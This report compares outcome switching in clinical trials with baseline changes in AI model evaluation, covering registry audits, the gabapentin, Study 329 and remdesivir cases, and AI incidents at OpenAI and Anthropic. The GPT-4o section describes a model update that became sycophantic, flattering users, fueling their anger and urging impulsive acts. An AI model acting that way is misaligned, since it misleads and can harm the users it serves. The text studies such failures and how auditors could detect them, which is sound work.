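Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 audits with a median of 65 trials each. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a published primary outcome that differed from the registered one. The middle half of the audits ranged from 17% to 45%. Where auditors gave details, the most common difference was a primary outcome that the researchers had never registered, which appeared in 13% of trials. In 9%, the paper omitted a registered primary outcome.

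Some of this spread may come from which version of the registry entry auditors compared with the paper, a choice they often didn't mention. Researchers can edit an entry at any time. The median discrepancy rate was 26% in the eighteen audits that used the entry as it stood on the day of the audit, and 41% in the six that used the outcome registered before enrollment began. Jones and colleagues infer that researchers often edit the registry afterward to match the paper.

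The inference is reasonable, but the audits covered different trials, and other differences between them could explain part of the gap. The 2023 review, with more than three times as many audits, found no clear effect of the registry version when it considered that factor alone. When it adjusted for five other characteristics, audits that used the latest version tended to find fewer discrepancies, but the result was not statistically significant. It estimated the average rate at 29% to 37% and predicted that a further audit could find anything from 10% to 68%.

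Of the 89 audits in the review, 35 did not report which registry version they had used, and 57 did not report whether any of the papers had disclosed the changes. The familiar figure of about a third is therefore a rate of discrepancies of all kinds, not of outcome switching, which is undeclared by definition.

### Changes that only the history shows

A better test compares several versions of the same trial's entry. Holst and colleagues did this for all 1,746 randomized trials that German university medical centers had completed between 2009 and 2017, registered in either of two public registries, and published by 2022. A program downloaded every past version of each entry. Two reviewers then compared the primary outcomes at four points: just after the trial started, just before it ended, just before publication, and in the latest entry.

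In 393 trials (23%), the registered primary outcome changed after the trial started, and in 142 (8%) the change was major. The entry changed between the end of the trial and publication in 159 trials, and after the results were published in 131.

Reading papers takes longer than comparing registry entries, so Holst and colleagues drew a random sample of 300 trials to read about and kept 292. They could then sort these trials by where a change was visible.

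| Where the primary outcome changed | Any change | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 131 (45%) | 225 (77%) |
| Only between the latest registry entry and the paper | 95 (33%) | 46 (16%) |
| Only between earlier registry versions | 41 (14%) | 13 (4%) |
| In both places | 25 (9%) | 8 (3%) |

Of the trials, 161 (55%) had some change and 67 (23%) had a major one. Only two of the 161 papers reported the change. One explained that some primary outcomes would appear in a separate article, and the other said that the new outcome was a more sensitive and direct measurement.

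The 41 trials in the third row are the closest counterpart to a quiet baseline reset. Suppose researchers register pain at six weeks as their primary outcome, later edit the entry to pain at twelve weeks, and publish the twelve-week result. A reader who checks the paper against the current entry will find that they match. The reader can see that the outcome was changed only by checking the registry history, which lists earlier versions of the entry with their dates.

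An AI developer can produce the same false match. If the developer replaces a stored refusal rate of 98% with 96%, a new model that refuses 96% of harmful requests shows no decline. Both figures can be accurate, and a reader who sees only those two has no reason to look for the original 98%. The larger group in the table, where the latest entry and the paper disagree, is a lesser problem for an outsider, because anyone who compares the two current documents can find the difference.

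The comparison has limits. Only 13 of the 41 hidden changes were major, and some of the others may just have added detail. Researchers may also have made some of the changes early, for good reasons, before anyone knew the results. The most important difference is that a trial registry keeps its old versions. A company that overwrites a baseline may not have the old version anymore. The same kind of audit would then find no hidden changes, even if there had been many.

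Smaller studies suggest that a publication's match with its current registry entry is weak evidence that nothing changed. *Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Tinnitus Trials* (van Beurden, van de Beek and colleagues, 2021) found that only five of 67 publications reported exactly the outcomes in the registry. Researchers had edited the registry entries for two of those five, one during enrollment and one after publication.

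Stoll, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, studied 87 trials from the first months of the pandemic and compared each publication with the latest registry entry. Among research teams that had registered in advance and later edited the outcome, 10 of 13 publications matched the registry. Among teams that had registered in advance and not edited the outcome, 8 of 17 publications matched, excluding those with registry entries too vague to judge. The numbers are small, and some trials appear twice, as a preprint and as a journal article. But an audit that relied on the latest entry would have rated the teams that edited afterward as more consistent.

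The problem persists. Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, compared the first and latest registry versions of 54 trials registered since 2017. In 26 of them (48%), researchers had made a change likely to affect how readers interpret the primary outcome. When less serious changes to primary and secondary outcomes are included, 51 trials had at least one change. In 50 of those 51, researchers made the changes after they had finished collecting primary outcome data, and in 19 of those 50, they made them after publication. Researchers disclosed a change for only five trials.

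These rates are much higher than the German ones, probably in part because Forbes and colleagues included only trials with results posted in the registry, and posting results may prompt researchers to describe their outcomes more fully. The most common change was a clarification or added detail, but a late clarification is hard to assess because someone who already knows the results can choose the wording that suits them.

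### How well auditors agree

Judging whether two descriptions name the same outcome takes judgment, so most audits use two raters and report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two raters in the sleep study agreed on 74% of trials, but their kappa was only 0.52 because they would have agreed on about 46% by chance.

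Holst and colleagues' raters agreed more closely when comparing registry versions with each other (0.81) than when comparing the registry with papers (0.46). Registries have a labeled field for the primary outcome, whereas 48 of the 292 papers never named one explicitly. For those papers, the raters used the outcome from the sample-size calculation or the first result mentioned. They settled disagreements by discussion, and leaving out the 48 papers did not alter the main findings. The hidden changes are the better-measured part of the study because they come from comparing structured entries. An AI developer who records the probes, scorer, settings and threshold in separate labeled fields would make later audits more reliable for the same reason.

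Software can compare registry entries without any raters, but it overcounts significant changes. Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, ran a script over 89,204 trials and found that the primary outcome entry had changed from the original in about 32% of them. When they read the entries for two diseases they knew well, they judged the change significant in only 12% of multiple sclerosis trials and 9% of diabetes trials. A log of every edit to a monitoring system would have the same weakness, because someone would still have to read it and decide which edits mattered.

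Auditors also need a precise baseline to compare against. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, began with a random sample of 559 published trials. Four were unregistered, 92 were registered only after they had finished, and 74 had registry entries with no clear primary outcome. That left 389 trials, so the auditors could not check 30% of the sample. A loosely worded baseline protects a developer in the same way, because nobody can show that the developer departed from it.

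### Whether the changes flatter the treatment

Of the 389 trials that Chen and colleagues could check, 130 (33%) had changed the primary outcome between registration and publication. In about half of these, the paper omitted the registered outcome or did not label it as primary.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether trials with changes reported larger benefits. They could calculate effects for 338 trials and converted them to odds ratios, which compare the odds of a bad result under the new treatment with the odds under the alternative. A ratio below 1 favors the new treatment. On average, the odds ratios in trials with changes were 0.84 times those in trials without (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). If a typical trial without changes reported an odds ratio of 0.80, a typical trial with changes would report about 0.67.

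In their summary, Chen and colleagues report this as a 16% larger effect and call it an overestimate, but their data support a weaker claim. The difference persisted after they adjusted for study design, funding and risk of bias. But when they left out the 74 trials with more than two treatment groups, the ratio rose to 0.96 and the confidence interval included 1, so there was no longer clear evidence of a difference. The ratio was also close to 1 when they left out trials with an unclear risk of bias. The comparison is also between different trials, and teams that change their outcomes may run less rigorous trials in other respects, or may be studying treatments that work better.

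A more direct approach is to check whether each change helped the result. Jones and colleagues found eight audits that had checked this, and in the median audit 50% of the changes favored a statistically significant finding. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often an innocent change would have the same effect. Stoll and colleagues examined 45 discrepancies in the COVID-19 trials. Eight favored the treatment, eight went against it, and 29 were impossible to judge. The researchers suggest that haste and error explain the discrepancies better than intent does.

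That may be right for the first months of a pandemic, but the 29 unclear cases weaken the argument. Some were rated unclear because the researchers had left the registered outcome out of the paper, so its result was unavailable. If any team dropped an outcome because the result was disappointing, its case would fall into this group.

Registries are also a poor guide to motive, because they seldom give a reason for a change. The number of recorded changes is ambiguous too. In the German study, changes within the registry were far more common in companies' trials than in other trials, 47% against 14%. Holst and colleagues think this may reflect better record-keeping, since a team that never updates its entry shows no edits. In the sleep study, industry funding was associated with fewer serious changes. Ranking AI developers by how many resets they declare is risky for the same reason, because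 the developer that declares the most may simply be the most honest.

### Protocol amendments

Besides a trial's planned outcomes, researchers also change who can take part, how many patients they need and how they will analyze the data. When a change affects an approved protocol, they normally submit a protocol amendment. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to an international standard for trial protocols, reports that researchers later modify 34% to 59% of approved protocols, depending on the study.

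The share may be higher among large publicly funded trials. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recent trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. Ninety had changed their methods, with 846 changes in total and up to 42 in one trial. About two-fifths of the changes were clarifications. Of the changes with known dates, 45% came within a year of ethical approval, when hospitals begin recruiting and discover what is unclear or impractical.

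Mott and colleagues found a stated reason for only 204 of the changes, or 24%. The most common reasons were recommendations from oversight committees, the COVID-19 pandemic, feedback from hospitals, and new clinical guidance. The researchers also checked where each change appeared.

| Type of change | Number | In the final report | In the protocol | In the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | 225 | 76% | 70% | 35% |
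| Outcomes | 190 | 74% | 70% | 33% |
| Statistical analysis | 62 | 63% | 68% | 3% |
| Blinding | 17 | 94% | 76% | 6% |

The final reports look far more open about changes than the papers in the German study, where two of 161 disclosed one. But Mott and colleagues could count a change only if at least one of these documents showed it, so the table leaves out any change the researchers never wrote down. No single document contained every change in the table, and the registry, which is the easiest for an outsider to search, omitted almost every change to the analysis. An auditor of AI models who checked only a public table of baselines could similarly miss changes to the scorer.

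Many amendments are avoidable. Kenneth Getz and colleagues at Tufts University have surveyed drug companies' trials three times, and Mott and colleagues summarize the results. In the 2016 survey, which covered 836 protocols, Getz's team judged nearly half of the amendments avoidable. The latest survey, from 2024, covered 2,188 amendments to 950 protocols. The team classed an amendment as completely avoidable if it corrected a flaw or inconsistency in the protocol, and as somewhat avoidable if it responded to slow recruitment or investigators' feedback. Amendments prompted by new evidence or regulators' demands counted as unavoidable, and the share of unavoidable amendments had grown since the earlier surveys. These classifications are the surveyors' judgments, and companies' trials include many early-stage studies, where plans change more often.

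*Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted* (Joshi, 2023) reviewed amendments at one English hospital trust and interviewed people who ran trials there. The most common purpose of the amendments was to recruit more patients. The interviewees said avoidable amendments came from rushed protocols and from planners who had not consulted the people who would carry out the work.

Estimates from 2016 put the average cost of implementing a protocol amendment in the United States at between $141,000 and $535,000. A baseline reset costs an AI developer much less, but each one breaks a series of comparable results and gives auditors another change to examine. Developers could avoid some resets by testing new probes and scorers on existing models before adding them to a baseline.

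### What makes a change legitimate

Medical standards allow changes to a trial after it begins. CONSORT, the main standard for reporting randomized trials, asks researchers to report important changes, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and to give the reason. Its accompanying guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), adds that they should report when each change occurred, because a change made after unblinding carries a different risk of bias. The guide calls changing an outcome based on unblinded data "much more problematic".

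The guide's example of good practice is a trial whose primary outcome was death from any cause. The board monitoring the trial looked at the overall death rate without seeing which patients had received which treatment. The rate was lower than expected, so the trial would have been too small to give a clear answer. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome, death or hospital admission for heart disease, which had been the first secondary outcome in the original plan.

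This was a major change under the scheme Holst and colleagues used, but it is easy to defend. The committee could not have chosen the new outcome to favor one side, because a low overall death rate shows that the test is too weak without showing which treatment is ahead. The old outcome also stayed in place beside the new one. An AI developer revising a scorer can get similar protection by asking reviewers to check it on a shuffled mix of answers from the old and new models, without telling them which model wrote which.

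The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators and companies, published its statistical guideline, E9, in 1998. E9 allows statisticians to revise the analysis plan after a blinded look at the data, but they should finish the plan before breaking the blind and record the dates of both. Under the guideline, redefining the primary outcome after unblinding is almost always unacceptable.

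Under a later addendum, E9(R1), researchers should define exactly what effect they want to measure, including how they will handle events that interrupt the plan, such as a patient switching drugs. Two analyses can share an outcome and still measure different effects if they handle such events differently. The two sets of scores for Fable 5, with and without answers from its fallback model, differed in the same way. According to Hopewell and colleagues, the experts who revised CONSORT did not agree to require these definitions.

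The rule about unblinded data has exceptions. An independent monitoring committee may see the results by treatment group and recommend a change, while the people running the trial do not see those results. In an adaptive trial, incoming data can trigger changes, but the researchers specify those changes in advance and so cannot choose them later.

SPIRIT covers the stage before a trial starts. Under it, researchers should include in the protocol a plan for telling the relevant people about important modifications. In its example, the sponsor discusses a change with the steering committee and informs investigators, the ethics committee and the registry. Substantial changes take effect only after the ethics committee approves them. An equivalent plan for an AI model, written before the first reset, would name who must approve a reset and who must be told about it.

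The weak point of these audits is their evidence of timing. A registry dates each edit, but it doesn't necessarily show when the researchers first saw the results. Holst and colleagues could tell whether a change came before or after a trial ended, but they had no dates for the data lock, the point after which nobody adds to the data. An outside auditor may therefore know exactly when an outcome changed but not whether the researchers had already seen the results, which matters most. AI developers could easily record this timing, because a computer can log the first time anyone runs a set of probes on a new model.

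## Case reports: hidden and declared changes

The registry audits counted changed outcomes, but they could seldom establish who had already seen the results. A few cases have better evidence, because a lawsuit forced a company to release its files or the people responsible published their own account. These cases show in detail how a change got past the people who might have stopped it. They can't show how common such changes are, because they are famous for being scandalous or unusually well documented. Three come from drug trials and three from AI companies.

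### Gabapentin: company files and journal articles

Gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, is an epilepsy drug that doctors also prescribed widely for pain and psychiatric conditions. The FDA had not approved these off-label uses. The drug's makers, Parke-Davis and later Pfizer, sponsored trials of several of them. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an account of ghostwriting in medicine, Parke-Davis also hired two communication companies to plan articles on the new uses and to pay clinicians to work on the articles with ghostwriters.

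Consumers and health insurers later sued Pfizer, which had to hand over internal documents about the trials. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* recounts that the plaintiffs' lawyers gave these documents to Kay Dickersin, a specialist in clinical trials, in 2008 so that she could write an expert report. Swaroop Vedula, Dickersin and colleagues published a comparison of the documents with the journal articles in 2009. They had an advantage over anyone working from a registry. *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, a later study by the same group, explains that the company's protocol showed what the researchers had planned, its internal research report showed what they had done, and the article showed what they chose to publish.

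NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, counts 21 trials and 12 published reports. In eight of the 12, the primary outcomes differed from those in the protocol. The protocols of the published trials named 21 primary outcomes. The reports kept 11 of these as primary, demoted four to secondary, omitted six, and added 12 new primary outcomes.

When a trial's internal documents showed no significant benefit on the planned primary outcome, the sponsors either did not publish the trial in full or published it with a different primary outcome. Five of the eight published trials that reported a significant benefit from gabapentin had a changed primary outcome.

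Stoll and colleagues often could not make this check for the COVID-19 trials. For gabapentin, the internal research reports still contained the results the articles left out. Someone who audits an AI model from its published system cards is like a reader who has only the journal articles. The company's evaluation logs would correspond to the research reports.

Pfizer rejected the conclusion. ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated* quotes a statement in which the company denied trying to mislead doctors and pointed out that the study grew out of a report written for litigation. The investigators of one trial, on pain after nerve injury, also responded in a letter to the journal, Gordh, Jensen and Kalso's *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin* (2010). Because Dickersin was the plaintiffs' expert, readers have good reason to want the documents themselves, and Pfizer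 agreed to waive confidentiality for those she had examined. The documents establish what the sponsors planned and what they published, but they are weaker evidence of why someone changed a particular outcome, since a clinical researcher and a marketing department can prefer the same measure for different reasons.

### Study 329: the planned measures stayed in print

The drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sponsored Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. The trial compared paroxetine with a placebo and with an older drug, imipramine. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in a leading child psychiatry journal in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

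The researchers had specified two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, which clinicians use to rate the severity of depression. One was the change in a patient's score, and the other was response, defined as a score below 8 or a fall of at least half. In a 2003 letter to the journal, quoted in the 1boringoldman blog post *the lesson of Study 329*, Jon Jureidini and Anne Tonkin used the article's own table to point out that paroxetine was not significantly better than placebo on either measure. Keller and colleagues had based their favorable conclusion on other measures.

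So a publication can still include the original measures but no longer base its verdict on them. An AI developer could likewise keep an old refusal test in an appendix and announce, based on a newer test, that safety had not declined.

The sponsor knew about the disappointing results before the article appeared. David Healy, who later helped reanalyze the trial, describes an internal company document stating that neither Study 329 nor another trial, Study 377, showed the drug working in minors. For commercial reasons, the document proposed publishing the favorable parts of Study 329. It became public at an FDA hearing in February 2004. Healy is a committed critic of the company, but other parts of the public record are consistent with his account. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 over the suppression and misreporting of trial data. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion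 to settle civil and criminal charges, including allegations that it helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial. The $3 billion also covered other conduct. Keller's group has denied that a ghostwriter wrote the article.

In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the trial using its original plan and data. According to *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* in Psychiatric News, they found no significant benefit from either drug on any primary or secondary outcome specified in advance. They also found more suicidal thoughts and behavior in the paroxetine group.

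The second finding depended on how the original team had labeled events. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the reanalysts obtained the original case report forms, the detailed records on each patient, for 34% of participants, or about 93 people. They judged that the original team had mislabeled some events, such as using "mood lability" where the records described suicidality. Comparing planned and published outcomes would not have revealed this, because the name of the measure had not changed. It is the same kind of problem as a faulty scorer, and only someone with the raw records can correct it.

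The reanalysts were hardly neutral, since Jureidini was among them. They examined detailed records for only a third of the patients, and recategorizing events takes judgment. Their conclusion about effectiveness is better supported, because the planned outcomes had already failed in the 2001 article's own figures.

Correcting the article itself took far longer than finding the problem. The journal added its first warning, an expression of concern, on September 30, 2025, about three weeks after the attorney George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and publisher. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), researchers had cited the article 451 times, some of them approvingly. Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ*, complained that the notice left out what the concerns were. A judge dismissed the lawsuit on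 March 24, 2026, because Murgatroyd had not shown that the article was a consumer product, so the ruling did not address the science. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that the journal had still not finished its own review.

For 22 years, a reader who found the article could easily miss the letter that contradicted it. A correction to a baseline has to be attached to the baseline entry and specify the error.

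### ACTT-1: a change made before the results

In early 2020, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) began a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was receiving the drug and who was receiving a placebo. The original primary outcome rated each patient's condition on day 15, on a scale of severity that included death. NIAID later replaced this with time to recovery, the number of days until a patient reached one of the three best levels on the scale.

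| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 20 | NIAID registers the day-15 scale as the primary outcome |
| March 22 | The trial's statisticians propose time to recovery |
| April 2 | NIAID makes the decision final |
| April 16 | The change appears in the public registry |
| April 19 | Enrollment closes |
| April 27 | An independent monitoring board reviews the results |
| April 29 | NIAID announces that remdesivir speeds recovery |

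According to the trial's published report, the statisticians who proposed the change did not know which treatment each patient had received and had seen no outcome data. The report gives the number of patients enrolled by then as 72, about 7% of the final 1,062, while KQED, a public broadcaster, gives it as 77. KQED attributes the change to results from Chinese studies, which made Clifford Lane, a senior NIAID scientist, and his team worry that a measurement on a single day could miss a real benefit, because nobody yet knew how long the illness lasted.

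The way the public learned of the change made it look much worse. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, presented the results at the White House on April 29. BMJ's *Remdesivir in the plague year* (2020) objected that neither NIAID's parent agency nor the drug's manufacturer mentioned in its announcement that the primary outcome had changed. People on Twitter found the change by comparing two versions of the registry entry, and to outsiders it looked like a government agency had replaced its main measure two weeks before declaring success. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fauci's announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (2020) criticized news organizations for largely missing the change.

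*Are there reasons to doubt remdesivir* (2020), an opinion article on KevinMD, noted that the registry had already listed three measures of time to recovery, as secondary outcomes 28, 29 and 30. When NIAID made time to recovery the primary outcome, it used a new definition instead of any of these three. The article also argued that researchers usually make this sort of change to rescue a trial of a failing drug.

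NIAID replied that it had made the change without knowledge of the trial's data and before any interim results existed. But researchers at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine argued in *The FDA has authorised remdesivir for use in COVID-19 patients* that NIAID seemed to have chosen the new outcome because it was more likely to give a positive result, when it should have chosen the outcome that mattered most to patients.

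That criticism combines two issues that should be separated. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a test has a 5% chance of showing an effect anyway. If researchers replace one outcome with another before seeing any results, the chance of a false success is still 5%. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes and choose afterward, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Outcomes in a real trial are related, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Choosing a more sensitive outcome before seeing results makes success more likely only if the drug has some effect. NIAID's reply is good on this point.

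It does not answer the concern about what matters to patients. Time to recovery measures something different from the risk of death, and when the result was announced, the reduction in deaths, from 11% to 8%, was not statistically significant. A developer who replaces a test of severe harms with a more sensitive test of minor ones faces the same objection, however early they made the decision.

NIAID also kept the old measure. Veeva's *Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT)*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the day-15 scale as a key secondary outcome. Lane told reporters that the trial would also have succeeded on the original outcome. His claim is much better evidence than a statement about motives, because readers can check it against the full results.

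NIAID's real failing was how it disclosed the change. It posted the decision on the registry 25 days after the proposal and two weeks after making it final. Outsiders therefore had to rely on NIAID's word for the earlier dates, although even the registry posting came 11 days before the board reviewed the results. One sentence in the announcement disclosing the change would have prevented much of the suspicion. CONSORT's rules on reporting changes apply to the full trial report, which came out in May, after most people had formed their opinion from the announcement.

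### GPT-4o: a behavior nobody had a test for

In the AI cases, the developers either had no test for the behavior that changed or had one too coarse to detect it. Unlike in the other cases, nobody picked a favorable measure after seeing the results.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated one under the same name. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

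OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated May 2, describes the pre-launch review in much more detail.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

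Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard test questions, and the results generally looked good, including on behavior. It then ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who received the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk with each new model, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

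No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI staff had also discussed the risk for some time. The company therefore had to weigh favorable numbers against the testers' vague unease, and it later described its decision to rely on the numbers as "the wrong call".

The favorable numbers had another weakness. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in A/B tests, and the update trained the model on the same kind of feedback. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test that relies on their ratings counts this as an improvement. An independent test needs a scorer whose mistakes differ from those of the training signal.

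OpenAI monitored the first two days of use and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it gave too little information in its release notes.

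Afterward, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioral problems block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Only the promise to act on testers' judgment deals directly with the April decision. A sycophancy test would catch a repeat of this failure, but not the next problem that nobody had thought to measure.

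Restoring the previous version undid only the latest update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024, and neither explanation gives a sycophancy score for any of them, so the restored version may have been close to the original or already more sycophantic. If no one had complained, the April version could have become the comparison model for the next update, and a successor that flattered users just as much would have seemed no worse.

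### Claude in 2025: the same model, served badly

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers in August 2025. The company eventually found three bugs in the systems that run the models and deliver their answers. It had not retrained the models or deliberately replaced them. Sam McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written for Anthropic, describes the bugs in detail.

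The first bug began on August 5, sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic among servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

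The other two bugs were introduced on August 25 and 26. A faulty setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer or make syntax errors in code. The third bug appeared when engineers removed a workaround in August. They had added it in December 2024 for a fault that sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options. They believed they had since fixed the cause, but the workaround had been masking a deeper error in the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. After the removal, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

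Anthropic ran evaluations throughout, but according to its postmortem, they "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the failures hard to examine.

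The first bug would have been hard to catch with an average score. Suppose the model passes 90% of test questions when requests are routed correctly and 40% when they are misrouted. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.4 points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for refusal rates, an auditor would need about 90,000 questions per version to detect this reliably. In the worst hour, the pass rate would fall by eight points and about 290 questions would be enough, but only if the auditor happened to test during that hour and through the same servers as the public.

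Averages can also hide how unevenly a fault affects users. After one misrouted message, a user's later messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, although the share of requests affected never exceeded 16%. On Google's cloud service, the share was less than 0.0004%. Two auditors testing Sonnet 4 through different services could therefore have reached different conclusions that were both correct.

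A snapshot does not cover the servers, the numerical precision or the software that selects each word, which limits what it can guarantee. A baseline entry should also record the service and hardware where the provider discloses them, and an auditor should occasionally rerun the same snapshot on the same probes. A difference between those runs would point to the service, since the model is nominally the same.

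Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), keeps a dated record of the investigation. On September 9 the company described two bugs as resolved and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped find them. Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected Claude Opus 3. Both entries remain visible, so readers can see how the account changed, much as they can with a trial's registry history.

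Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who questioned this response and was surprised that there were apparently no unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. His criticism is reasonable for the third bug, where directly checking that the most likely word was still available would have been far more sensitive than a general test of quality. But such checks only find faults that somebody has anticipated, and traffic sent to the wrong server needs a different kind of monitoring. Anthropic did add one narrow check, for unexpected foreign characters.

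### Claude Code in 2026: a change that passed the first tests

A similar episode the next spring included a measured comparison, which the earlier ones lacked, that separated a change in the product from a change in the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, each with its own dates.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code asked its models to do, because long delays sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had produced slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic explained the decision to users inside the product. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Declaring the change had not made it the right decision, but users knew which setting to object to. They could also change it themselves,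 though most kept the new default.

The second change, on March 26, was a bug. Anthropic meant to delete a model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software instead kept deleting it on every later turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug went undetected through code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing the bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since said it will have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers receive.

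The third change is the most instructive about baselines. On April 16 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to give long answers. On the same day it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. When complaints continued, the company ran broader tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop on both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

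A comparison of Claude Code before and after April 16 would have mixed the effects of the new model and the new prompt. By testing both models with and without the line, Anthropic could separate the two effects, much as in a bridging run. The first round of testing also compared the old and new prompts fairly, but its questions were not sensitive to what the line did, which shows why a clean result on a narrow set of probes is weak grounds for a reset.

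According to Anthropic, none of the three changes affected the API, so an auditor who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong while people using the programming tool were getting worse results.

### The cases compared

| Case | Timing | Knowledge of results | Record | Reason | Original measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabapentin | Between protocol and publication | Sponsors had them | Internal files, released through a lawsuit | Disputed | Six of 21 planned outcomes omitted |
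| Study 329 | By publication in 2001 | Sponsor had them | Trial plan, article and a leaked-out company document | Commercial, by Healy's account | Reported, but no longer the basis of the verdict |
| ACTT-1 | A month after registration | Proposers had none | Public registry, updated late | Day 15 might miss a benefit | Kept as a key secondary outcome |
| GPT-4o | Update of April 2025 | Good scores and testers' doubts, but no sycophancy score | OpenAI's later accounts | Expected improvement | None existed for sycophancy |
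| Claude, 2025 | August and September 2025 | Evaluations missed the fault | Status page and postmortem | Unintended | Evaluations continued but were not sensitive enough |
| Claude Code prompt | April 16, 2026 | First tests showed no loss | Anthropic's later account | Shorter answers | A broader test added afterward |

In the drug trials, what the researchers knew when they made the change matters more than how large the change was. NIAID replaced its only primary outcome, which is a major change by any audit's definition, and the result is still credible. The gabapentin sponsors had the disappointing results in their files. In the AI cases, not knowing the results was part of the failure. Keeping decision-makers blind to the results prevents a biased choice among measures, but it doesn't help if none of the measures covers the behavior that is changing.

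The quality of the record largely determined how long it took to discover a change. Strangers found the ACTT-1 change within about two weeks of its posting, because the registry kept the earlier version. The gabapentin changes came to light only after a lawsuit, as much as a decade or so after the articles appeared. Companies wrote the accounts of the AI cases themselves, after the event, and outsiders cannot confirm which tests passed or what the testers reported. The accounts are believable partly because they contain embarrassing admissions, but a company can choose which failures to write about.

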